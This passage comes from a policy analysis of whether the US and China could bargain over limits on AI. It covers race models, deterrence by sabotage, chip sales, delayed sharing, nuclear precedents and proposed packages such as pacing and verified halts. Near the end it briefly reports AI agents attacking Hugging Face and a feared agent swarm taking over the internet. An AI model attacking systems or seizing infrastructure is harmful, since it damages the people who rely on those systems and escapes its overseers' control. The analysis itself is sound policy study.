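Washington also has reason to suspect a trap. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing claims to be behind and then wins concessions in negotiations. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration, both of which produced agreements that Washington later thought had disadvantaged American companies. Any limit on AI would arouse suspicion on one side, because Chinese officials could say that equal limits preserved the American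 lead, and American officials could say that a limit allowing China to catch up confirmed their suspicions of Beijing.

### When waiting makes the follower weaker

Expected changes in power are a more serious obstacle to agreement than the current gap. The previous section described a winner that stops paying because nobody can make it continue. Fearon and another political scientist, Robert Powell, used the same commitment problem to explain why a declining country might start a war. It may prefer a damaging fight now to a peace in which its rival can soon dictate terms. Powell showed that the danger is greatest when the shift in power is large and rapid.

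Suppose, with invented numbers, that China could disrupt the American AI programme today and secure an outcome worth 35, after subtracting its losses from the conflict. If it waits until the United States has a decisive advantage, it could extract only 10. The United States could promise China 40 for waiting, but would later have no reason to give more than 10. To make waiting worthwhile for China, the United States would have to hand over at least 25 now, in a form it could not take back.

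If China's position instead fell from 35 to 30 over the coming year, a transfer of 5 would be enough for that year, and the two governments could then bargain again. The United States might have to hand over just as much in total, but only a little at a time. A slowly growing lead therefore leaves room for a series of small bargains, whereas a sudden leap in capability could require one very large transfer that no American government would make.

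### Is a close race easier to stop?

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. They were responding to American commentators who concluded from DeepSeek's success that the United States had to race harder. If the two countries are level, each has a serious chance of being dominated by the other. Countries that fear domination more than they desire it should then prefer a truce, which would still let both enjoy faster growth, better science and cures for diseases.

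For example, suppose winning the race is worth 100 to either country, losing it is worth −300, and an equal truce is worth 20 to each.

| US chance of winning | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China | Who prefers the equal truce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −100 | −100 | Both |
| 75% | 0 | −200 | Both |
| 95% | 80 | −280 | China only |

The argument holds for a truce on equal terms, which the United States rejects once it is confident enough of winning. But even when the United States is 95% confident, both countries would prefer some unequal bargains to racing. A bargain worth 85 to the United States and −50 to China, for instance, is better for each than the race. In this example, a lead means that China must concede more to get an agreement, but an agreement is still possible.

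Disagreement about the odds can still prevent an agreement. If Chinese leaders put their own chance of winning at 70%, racing is worth −20 to them, and they will refuse a bargain worth −50. American leaders who are 95% confident of winning will refuse a bargain much more generous to China. Both governments will therefore race, even though their estimates cannot both be right.

Goldstein and Salib also consider races with what they call momentum, in which each step ahead is worth more than the last. For example, AI that is 5% better than a rival's might bring an extra 5% of world output, while AI that is 10% better might bring an extra 20%. Momentum is likely if AI speeds up AI research. In such a race, the leading country has good reason to race harder. When two countries are level, neither gains much from extra investment, because the other can match it. This implies that the best time for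 a truce is before either country pulls away, and that the case for one weakens quickly afterwards.

They play down a drawback of a close race. If the truce fails, two countries that are level have less room for caution than one with a comfortable lead, as the race models in an earlier section showed. A president who expects the talks to fail will want a longer lead, even if trying to build one makes failure more likely.

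### War before the lead becomes decisive

Katzke and Futerman direct their argument at people who believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true and Chinese leaders know it, an American project threatens China's survival, and Beijing may attack before the project is finished. It might use only cyber operations or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game about racing to superintelligence in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

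Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but its power stations, supply chains and researchers would be hard to conceal. Or China might think it could win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety. Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If Chinese spies can steal the American work, the United States loses its lead, and if they cannot, China is more tempted to attack.

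They conclude that racing is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each country wants to race only if it expects the other to race. In their example, both countries get 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should refrain if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance, about 11%, that its rival will too. Verification could then be far from perfect and still give each country enough confidence to refrain.

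The 11% figure depends on how much a country loses by trusting a rival that cheats. Katzke and Futerman assume elsewhere that governments regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If misplaced trust were worth −20 instead of 0, a country would need to be 72% confident of its rival's restraint. If a long lead let the United States notice the cheating and recover, misplaced trust might be worth only −5 to it, and it would need to be 43% confident. China would still need to be 72% confident, so in this version of the game a lead makes trust easier only for the leader.

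A government that valued sole possession of superintelligence at more than 10 would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped. Katzke and Futerman answer that such a government would be overlooking the risks of war, loss of control, and whoever ran the project using it to overturn democracy at home. That answer would persuade only leaders who believe in those dangers. They also assume that states behave rationally and that a superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary AI work, though they admit the second assumption may stop holding if developers learn to train such systems with less compute.

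Rendall and colleagues describe how fear could increase the danger even if no one plans a war. In a security dilemma, the steps one country takes to protect itself make another less safe, and the second country responds in ways that alarm the first. For example, even a mistaken fear that American AI could find China's missile launchers and submarines might make Chinese commanders quick to fire in a crisis. A nuclear power that was falling behind might also let machines decide whether to launch, as the Soviet Union planned to do with its "dead hand" system if Soviet leaders died. A growing American lead could therefore make it harder to keep the one AI promise that both presidents have confirmed, that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons.

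Rendall and colleagues give several good reasons to doubt that Beijing would attack, including the difficulty of eliminating a rival's AI programme. But they also compare Beijing's choice to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war to stop a change in the balance of power.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. If one country seemed about to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable its AI project, starting with covert measures and escalating if those failed. Because every government would expect this, none would try for dominance. They call the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

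A credible threat of this kind might help negotiations. The leader could no longer expect to get beyond its rivals' reach by waiting, and the follower would have less reason to strike in desperation. In the commitment example above, if China could sabotage an American project later, its future position would not fall to 10.

Critics doubt that the threat would be credible. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney called their reply "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", and David Abecassis of MIRI argued that the plan needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a government would have to infer from incomplete intelligence that a laboratory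 was close to dominance. It could act too early and attack an ordinary business, or too late, when the project might already be strong enough to resist.

The threat of sabotage could also damage the agreement it was supposed to support. Inspectors need to know where data centres are, but countries that expected sabotage would hide and scatter theirs. If a government disclosed all its sites, its rival could use the list to choose targets.

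### Geneva, 2024

The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, when the United States was ahead and had already tightened its chip controls once. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back.

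The Geneva meeting supports the claim that a follower will see talk of limits as part of an effort to keep it behind. It also supports part of the opposite case, because the Chinese officials raised export controls to seek relief from them, so the United States had something to trade. There is no sign that the Americans offered a trade, so the meeting cannot show whether one would have worked.

Sullivan explains the failure differently. He thinks Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, and so found loss of control too abstract to be relevant to how China was using AI. If he is right, the talks might have gone just as badly between two equal powers. And six months later, with the American lead and the chip controls still in place, Xi joined Biden in the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

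The release of Mythos offers a second comparison because it made the American lead more visible. According to the Los Angeles Times, shared alarm about the model's ability to break into computer systems prompted quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. This fits the view that a visible lead makes the follower more willing to negotiate. But the newspaper also describes the discussions as a reversal by the Trump administration, which had shown little interest in such talks. The United States' fear of its own technology may have mattered more than any change in Beijing's estimate of the race.

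### One week in November 2026

Washington released its rule on foreign data centres on Monday 16 November, and it took effect on Thursday, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. On Friday Bessent announced their understanding on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he insisted that this had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he welcomed the limits on remote access and said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

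A new chip restriction does not automatically stop Beijing from discussing AI safety. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed one such restriction, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety when he met Trump three days after its release.

The sequence does not show that the rule helped produce the understanding. The leaders were going to meet anyway, and the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive may explain the timing of the rule. Both governments also had other reasons to stay on good terms. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 and that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. He Weiwen, a Chinese economist quoted by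 the Global Times, said the United States needed to take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced. If the Chinese government agrees, it may still ask for something in return for having met Trump so soon after the rule.

The week's events also provide little evidence about limits on AI development. In Shenzhen the two governments reached an understanding on one of the few AI questions where the American lead hardly matters. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions leaves each country free to build the best AI it can, so China could accept it without accepting second place. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that progress on farm trade would be easier than on AI and chip controls, and might build trust.

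### When a lead leaves room for a bargain

The size of the lead affects what kind of agreement is possible. The best Chinese models are roughly four to seven months behind the best American ones, so neither government can be sure of winning, which should make a truce attractive to both. But the American advantage in compute is larger than its lead in models, and Washington may expect it to widen that lead. A dominant lead might make Beijing yield, as Adler suggests, but before the United States achieved one, there would be a period when China could see it coming and still had time to act.

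Both governments also need roughly similar estimates of the gap between them. Fist and colleagues want American intelligence agencies to collect more information on Chinese AI. That would improve Washington's estimate of the odds but not Beijing's, and China cannot easily see models that American companies use internally before release. Chinese leaders will reject terms they would otherwise accept if they overrate their chances, and they may panic if they overrate the American lead. Limited disclosure of what the best unreleased models can do could reduce both errors, although it would also reveal to a rival which capabilities are within reach.

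A steady lead is easier to negotiate over than a growing one, because the follower does not have to fear that next year's terms will be much worse. The November rule was meant to widen the gap. Washington could instead offer to keep its controls as they are while talks continue, in return for a Chinese step of similar value. The United States would give up some future advantage but none of its present lead.

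Finally, the leader has to say what it would accept. Hughes named the ships the United States would scrap and those he wanted Britain and Japan to scrap, so the other delegations could judge the offer and see what they would get in return. Neither Bessent's account of Shenzhen nor the Chinese one mentions any limit on AI development that would earn China relief from the chip rules. Chinese officials who favour slowing down therefore cannot tell Xi what China would get for it.

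## Does sharing erode a lead or buy restraint?

If Washington did promise Beijing something in return for restraint, much of what Beijing might want would also help Chinese companies catch up. The United States would lose anywhere from a day of its lead to nearly all of it, depending on what it gave.

### What each gift costs

Sharing finished products erodes the US lead the least. A Chinese hospital that receives a cancer drug designed by American AI learns almost nothing about how to train the AI. Sharing access to a model over the internet erodes the lead somewhat more, because customers can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation.

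Cash shortens the lead only if the recipient can use it to advance its AI, and export controls make that expensive. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, sellers in mainland China were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips by the end of October 2026, three times the price a year earlier. At that price, $1 billion buys about 9,000 chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of roughly two million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If the compute behind the best models grows fivefold a year, as in the earlier calculations, another 9,000 chips would advance China by about a day.

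The H200 does about as many calculations per second as the H100. By the same method, 200,000 H200s would shorten the US lead by about three weeks, and 600,000 would shorten it by about two months. These figures are somewhat too high because China has added chips since 2025.

Giving Chinese developers the weights of the best American model would close the gap in models at once, but only until the next American release. Sharing training know-how would have a more lasting effect, since they could use it to build their next model too.

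### How safety research can backfire

The United States has an obvious reason to share safety research with China, because an accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans. But *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024) describes safety and speed as competing for the same resources, so a developer can respond to an improvement in safety by shifting resources to speed.

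Suppose a Chinese developer has 100 units of compute and must use 40 for safety work to keep the risk of disaster at 10%. An American method then lets it do the same work with 20. The developer could keep using 40 and reduce the risk, or it could use 20, leave the risk at 10%, and increase the compute for capabilities from 60 units to 80. In the second case, American researchers would have sped up the Chinese project by a third without making it safer.

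The leader might then become less careful as well. In the earlier race model, a leader five months ahead could raise its safety level to about 0.63 if both countries had a method that cut the time needed for full precautions from 25 months to ten. In an extension of the model where only the United States has the method, it can keep full safety, because China would have to drop four-fifths of its precautions to overtake and would gain nothing by doing so. If the method is shared, China can overtake while keeping more of its precautions, so it has more reason to try.

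That calculation no longer applies once the leader has won. If China could still build its own superintelligence a few months later, Americans would want it to have the best safety methods available. The United States might therefore do better to share them once its own system is safe, or once both countries have accepted a limit that stops them from using better safety methods to develop AI faster.

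A rival's hostility matters too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't take this risk unless it catches up with the leader. The danger comes from a laggard that is both very hostile and close behind, so help that strengthens such a rival could make an accident more likely.

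Some safety knowledge would not help a rival move faster. A lock that prevents an unauthorised nuclear launch, for example, does not make the warhead more powerful. Yet nuclear powers have a mixed record of sharing even such technology, according to *Keep your enemies safer*, an article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. He argues that scientists can pass on complex methods without giving away secrets only if they have worked together enough to trust each other. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began exchanging security techniques in 1994, but the exchanges ended in 1999 amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs. Protecting model weights from theft is a similar problem in AI, although the United States is unlikely to want to teach China how to keep out American spies.

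### Selling chips to a rival

Nvidia's chip sales to China are the closest thing to a real-world test of sharing with a rival. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, defended them to members of Congress on 1 December. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) reports his view that sales make China dependent on American technology, whereas a complete ban would push it to build its own chip industry. Nvidia also has a financial interest in the Chinese market, which Huang once valued at $50 billion.

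Jensen Huang's critics think Nvidia has helped China close the gap. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accused the company of a disregard for national security that "endangered America's lead in the AI race" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). At the Senate hearing on 3 December, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting profits for years by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Much of this anger concerns smuggled chips, but it has also weakened the case for legal sales.

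In 2026 the US allowed more sales of Nvidia's H200 chips than China would accept. By early November, about 600,000 were in Hong Kong while Nvidia's customers waited for permission to import them. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. CNA also cites a July report that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to use these chips for training and to favour Chinese processors for running models.

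Nvidia earned $2.4 billion, about 2% of its revenue, from licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) says the figure covers the whole Hopper generation, not just the H200. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

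The Chinese government has also weakened Huang's argument by letting in American chips for training, where they do most to close the gap, while keeping customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies would probably buy far more American chips if they could. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, at list prices totalling over $35 billion. The small number of approved H200s weakens the critics' argument too, since 200,000 would shorten the US lead by only about three weeks. Selling all 600,000 would be a more serious concession, because the gap between the best US and Chinese models is four to seven months.

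Neither argument is about restraint, and the United States did not ask China for any. The conditions that Financial Express lists include a 25% tariff on eligible H200s that passed through the United States, but none of them limits the AI that China may develop.

In November Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips "in two years or three years", because by then American companies would "have something else". The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reports that he also called the H200 "sort of semi-obsolete". He leaves office in January 2029, so the decision may fall to his successor. Congress might prevent such sales through the AI Overwatch Act, which had reached final negotiations over the annual defence bill. On 29 November, Trump claimed that the United States was "10 years ahead of anybody because of that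 chip", according to Anews' *Trump says Nvidia's new chips could make its Blackwell AI chip obsolete* (2026). If Trump believes this, he will see little danger in selling old chips, but estimates put the gap between American and Chinese models at months.

### Sharing with a delay

Trump was describing delayed sharing, in which the leader hands over a technology once it has something better. Suppose China can match what the United States had six months ago and advances at three-quarters of American speed. Suppose also that the United States shares its models and training methods when they reach a certain age.

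| US policy | Lead at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Share after 9 months | 6 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Share after 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Share after 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |

Sharing technology after a nine-month delay gives China nothing for the first year, because its own technology is newer than what it would receive. A six-month delay keeps the US lead at its present size. To give China an immediate gain, the United States would have to share technology less than six months old and give up part of its lead.

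A delay protects a lead much less with chips than with algorithms, because chips can be combined. Four old chips can do much of the work of a new one that is four times as fast, whereas a second copy of an old algorithm adds nothing. The old chips use more electricity, but China has plenty of it. The H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's latest Rubin chips (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*), yet Chinese processors still can't match some of its capabilities. Limiting the number of chips protects a lead better than waiting for them to age. The January rule allowed China half as many H200s as American customers received, and the same limit on Blackwells could let through an enormous amount of computing power.

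### A formal case for sharing

*The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models delayed sharing as a bargain between two countries. Both are working through a series of discoveries towards a breakthrough that decides the race, and neither knows how many discoveries remain. In each period a country can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both countries. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and whenever the leader makes a discovery it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either country cheats, both go back to racing.

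The leader is then sure to reach the breakthrough first, and both countries suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but receives a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research.

Sharing knowledge can secure a rival's restraint in cases where cash fails. A leader that only pays its rival keeps pulling ahead, which creates the commitment problem described earlier. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, so the leader has to keep sharing. In other cases only cash works, particularly when discoveries come slowly.

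Stafford and Trager describe a Goldilocks effect, in which the pact holds only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large. In one of their examples, losing the race is four times as bad as winning is good. Both countries keep to the pact when the gap is two discoveries. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning, and with a gap of three or more, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. Higher stakes can make cooperation easier. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, the pact fails at any gap because the leader has too little to fear from a race.

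Both countries can sometimes keep the pact even when the leader cannot see what the laggard is doing. A laggard that researches in secret must pay for the work and may cause an accident that exposes it. If the breakthrough is far off, cheating may not be worth the expense.

Present conditions are less favourable. The pact works best when no single discovery is likely to decide the race, because the laggard then expects to receive technology for a long time. A lagging government that expects superintelligence within two years would expect to benefit from shared technology only briefly before it lost the race. The pact also breaks down if ordinary AI is too profitable, since neither side will then give up research or its exclusive discoveries. Nvidia's data centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to October, which suggests that customers already expect to earn a lot from AI.

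Stafford and Trager's model shows that a leader can sometimes gain by keeping its rival within reach, but it leaves out war and sabotage. Their paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022, and they derived the Goldilocks effect partly from numerical examples rather than a complete proof.

### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager take their main example from nuclear technology. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* how, from 1944, scientists and officials looked for a way to avoid a nuclear arms race while sharing the benefits of atomic energy. After the Baruch Plan failed, the United States went ahead with the sharing. President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace in 1953, and over the following years it helped dozens of countries obtain research reactors, fuel and training in return for promises to use them peacefully.

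The Non-Proliferation Treaty tied sharing to a much stronger promise. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected that the ban would permanently divide the world into haves and have-nots and give them nothing in return, so the superpowers revised the draft. The final treaty requires these countries not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article IV commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

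Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. *The IAEA Solution* partly credits civilian nuclear aid, which it suggests helped persuade Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons. Alliances and security guarantees also played a part. Ukraine is a discouraging example for any country considering a similar trade, because in the 1990s it gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory partly in return for security assurances that Russia later violated by invading.

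India's programme shows how civilian aid can help a country build a bomb. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it, both for peaceful purposes. India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, used plutonium from the reactor in a nuclear explosion in 1974. Most major suppliers then began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, and the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of aid persuaded some countries to join.

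The statistical evidence is also mixed. Studies by Matthew Kroenig, by Matthew Fuhrmann, and by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow suggest that countries that receive nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. Fuhrmann also found that countries in the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme. Neither pattern proves causation, because a government that wants the option of a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors, and one that doesn't want a bomb gives up little by signing. The kind of aid matters too. Kroenig studied sensitive assistance, meaning help with technology close to the weapon itself. The nearest equivalents in AI are model weights and training know-how, not access to a chatbot.

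*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that scholars still dispute whether the IAEA system has done more harm than good. Rafael Grossi, who runs the agency, concedes that the system has failed to stop several countries from getting nuclear weapons. But in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, he calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have".

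### Would the bargain work with China?

China's nuclear history is a reason to doubt that sharing buys restraint. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised to help China build an atomic bomb and to supply a sample weapon. It withdrew the offer in June 1959. China code-named its own bomb project 596, after that date, and tested a bomb in 1964. The Soviet help had probably sped up the Chinese programme, and its withdrawal gave Beijing a lasting argument for self-reliance. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, as one of the five countries the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

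The treaty therefore never depended on persuading a country of China's standing to give up the bomb. *The IAEA Solution* acknowledges that minor powers under a major power's nuclear protection will forgo a technology in cases where major powers would find it too risky to do so. In Stafford and Trager's pact, Xi would have to stop China's most advanced AI research and accept an American victory, in return for technology that was already several months old. Beijing already limits its purchases of American chips because it fears dependence, so it would probably reject those terms. It might value the same technology more if it were added to limits that bound both countries, since it would not then be conceding the race.

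The nuclear bargain fits third countries better. Malaysia or Brazil might accept inspections and promise not to train models above an agreed size, in return for chips and access to American models. Either would give up a race it was unlikely to win. The United States would lose little of its lead as long as Chinese developers could not rent the chips, which Washington's November rule is meant to prevent. Such deals could limit the number of competitors but would not slow China.

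*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from nuclear comparisons. But peaceful and harmful uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Turning a civilian reactor's fuel into a bomb takes a separate effort that inspectors may notice, whereas the chips and models that a hospital uses can also be used to plan a cyberattack. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could conceivably take only hours, minutes or even seconds, though others might take months. In the fastest cases, inspectors might have no time to react before a country broke out of an agreement.

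### Paying for verified steps

With the staged deliveries described earlier, the United States could compare what it gave up at each step with what it got. Washington could, for instance, deliver one new chip for every two existing chips that China placed under inspection. Delivering 200,000 H200s would shorten the US lead by about three weeks and put 400,000 of China's existing chips under inspection. That is more than Epoch AI's low estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Beijing would have to reveal chips that its companies should not have, and Washington would have to promise not to punish their owners.

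If China can break out of an agreement quickly, the United States should share benefits in exchange for steps that are slow to undo. A pause alone is worth little, because China could restart a paused training run the same day. Unsealing and reinstalling stored chips, or rebuilding the fast connections between them, would take longer, and any inspectors still on site would see the work begin.

The hardest problem may be finding something that Beijing wants and Washington can safely offer. China has been reluctant to take even the H200s it could have bought. It would probably value chipmaking tools more, because they would help it make its own chips and depend less on the United States. But those tools would erode the American advantage in hardware, and stopping deliveries later would not easily restore it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on such equipment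 were crucial to a lead that "has to be sustained", according to Head Topics. An administration that shared his view would want much more than an inventory of chips before relaxing those controls.

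## Which combinations could both governments accept?

The US government is unlikely to trade chipmaking tools directly for Chinese restraint while it regards those tools as crucial to its lead. Other proposals combine the three strategies so that each government gets something it wants by accepting something it would rather avoid. So far Trump and Xi have accepted only the least demanding of these proposals, in which the two countries keep competing but add a few safeguards, such as a hotline for AI incidents.

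Four other packages would require more. In an allied lead, the United States and its allies get ahead together and share AI's benefits with countries that join them. In pacing with chip controls, American companies slow down while Washington continues to restrict China's access to chips. Under parity, both countries have equally good AI. In a verified halt, both countries stop developing more powerful AI, inspectors check that they have stopped, and side payments make stopping more attractive.

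| | Allied lead | Pacing with chip controls | Parity | Verified halt | Limited safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Allies set safety rules and control chips, then share benefits with new members | Evaluators enter US companies, democracies agree limits, then talks with China | China catches up or joins a shared project, then both advance together | Declare chips, stop large training runs, admit inspectors, make payments | Hotline, shared definitions, a few narrow promises |
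| Washington gains | A longer lead and more partners | Time for safety work while still ahead | Less risk of war or of a Chinese victory | The most time for safety work | Warning of Chinese accidents |
| Washington gives up | Some AI income | Some speed | Its lead | Further AI progress and the income from it | Very little |
| Beijing gains | AI benefits, if it joins | Less danger from American accidents | Equally good AI | No American superintelligence, plus payments | Warning of American accidents |
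| Beijing gives up | Its independence in AI | Its best chance of catching up | Some secrecy, and the hope of winning | Further AI progress and some secrecy | Very little |
| First likely defection | Beijing refuses to join, or an ally sells it restricted equipment | A US company refuses to slow down, or Beijing refuses an unequal limit | A secret project in either country | Hidden research in either country | Silence after an embarrassing incident |
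| Verification needed | Checks on members and their cloud companies | Evaluators in US companies, later in Chinese ones | Searches for secret projects | Checks on chips, data centres and research | Almost none |
| If China took the lead | Collapses | Collapses unless limits already bind both | Could survive | Could survive if the halt still held | Survives |

### An allied lead with benefits for those who join

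In October 2024 Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep authoritarian governments from buying advanced chips and the equipment to make them. As *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes the strategy, the coalition would then use AI to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy (the "carrot"). Autocracies would have a reason to stop competing and accept the benefits, and the technology would then help their citizens get around censorship.

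Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) sets out rules for a similar coalition. Members would hold their own developers to common safety standards, share AI's benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and work together to keep nonmembers from building or acquiring dangerous models. The shared benefits would compensate countries for the burden of the rules, and chip controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them. A central organisation would write the standards, and each government would enforce them at home. A country that broke them could lose access to advanced chips.

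Poorer members of the coalition could choose from subsidised access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe warns that a country might accept chips or model weights, then leave the coalition and keep them. The coalition could prevent this by offering only benefits it can withdraw, but Washington's 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models in June shows why other governments might not want to rely on such benefits.

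For Beijing, accepting the entente would be close to surrender. China would have to accept its rivals' military superiority in exchange for technology that Amodei hoped would weaken the Party's censorship. The history of arms control may not reassure Beijing either. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a conversation in Beijing in which an American columnist brought up US–Soviet nuclear coordination and his Chinese counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

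The best reply is to separate safety from the promotion of democracy. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends assuring Beijing that the United States does not mean to destabilise its government, because Chinese leaders who felt less threatened might take more precautions with AI. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join the coalition, so China might qualify by meeting the safety standards. But China's rivals would have written the rules and could expel it. An American promise not to interfere in China would also become harder to believe as the coalition's military superiority grew.

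The strategy has Western critics too. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls it fundamentally flawed and contrary to US security interests. He argues that researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so the democracies might win the race and then lose control of the AGI.

The United States can start on this package without China's consent, and its chip controls already resemble the first stage. The coalition's power depends on its control of the chip supply chain, where the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value, by O'Keefe's figures. Expulsion would no longer be much of a punishment if China built an independent chip industry, and if China also took the lead in AI, it could offer better benefits than the coalition.

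### Pacing with chip controls

By September 2026 Amodei was calling for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the danger if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before AI became critically powerful.

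He proposed three steps, which could overlap. Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check how it trains models as well as how the finished models behave. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

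The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains how Dario Amodei would approach China. The United States would keep its chip controls and try to widen its lead over the next three to five years. Amodei thinks this would leave more room to negotiate limits later. Early agreements would be narrow, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might follow.

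According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter that AI company employees signed in July urges Washington to support international efforts to pace automated AI development but does not define how. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Because the letter leaves this open, someone who wants equal limits for both countries could support it as easily as Amodei can.

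He wants chip controls as well as pacing because slower Chinese progress would let American companies slow down for longer before losing their lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and slow to half speed. If Chinese companies advance at the old American speed, they catch up after a year, and safety researchers gain an extra six months. If chip controls hold Chinese companies to three-quarters of the old American speed, they catch up after two years, and safety researchers gain a full year. At 60% of that speed, they catch up after five years, and safety researchers gain two and a half years.

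Amodei's extra year or two therefore depends on how much the controls slow China. But Chinese companies also learn from American models, so slower American progress might slow them too, even without an agreement.

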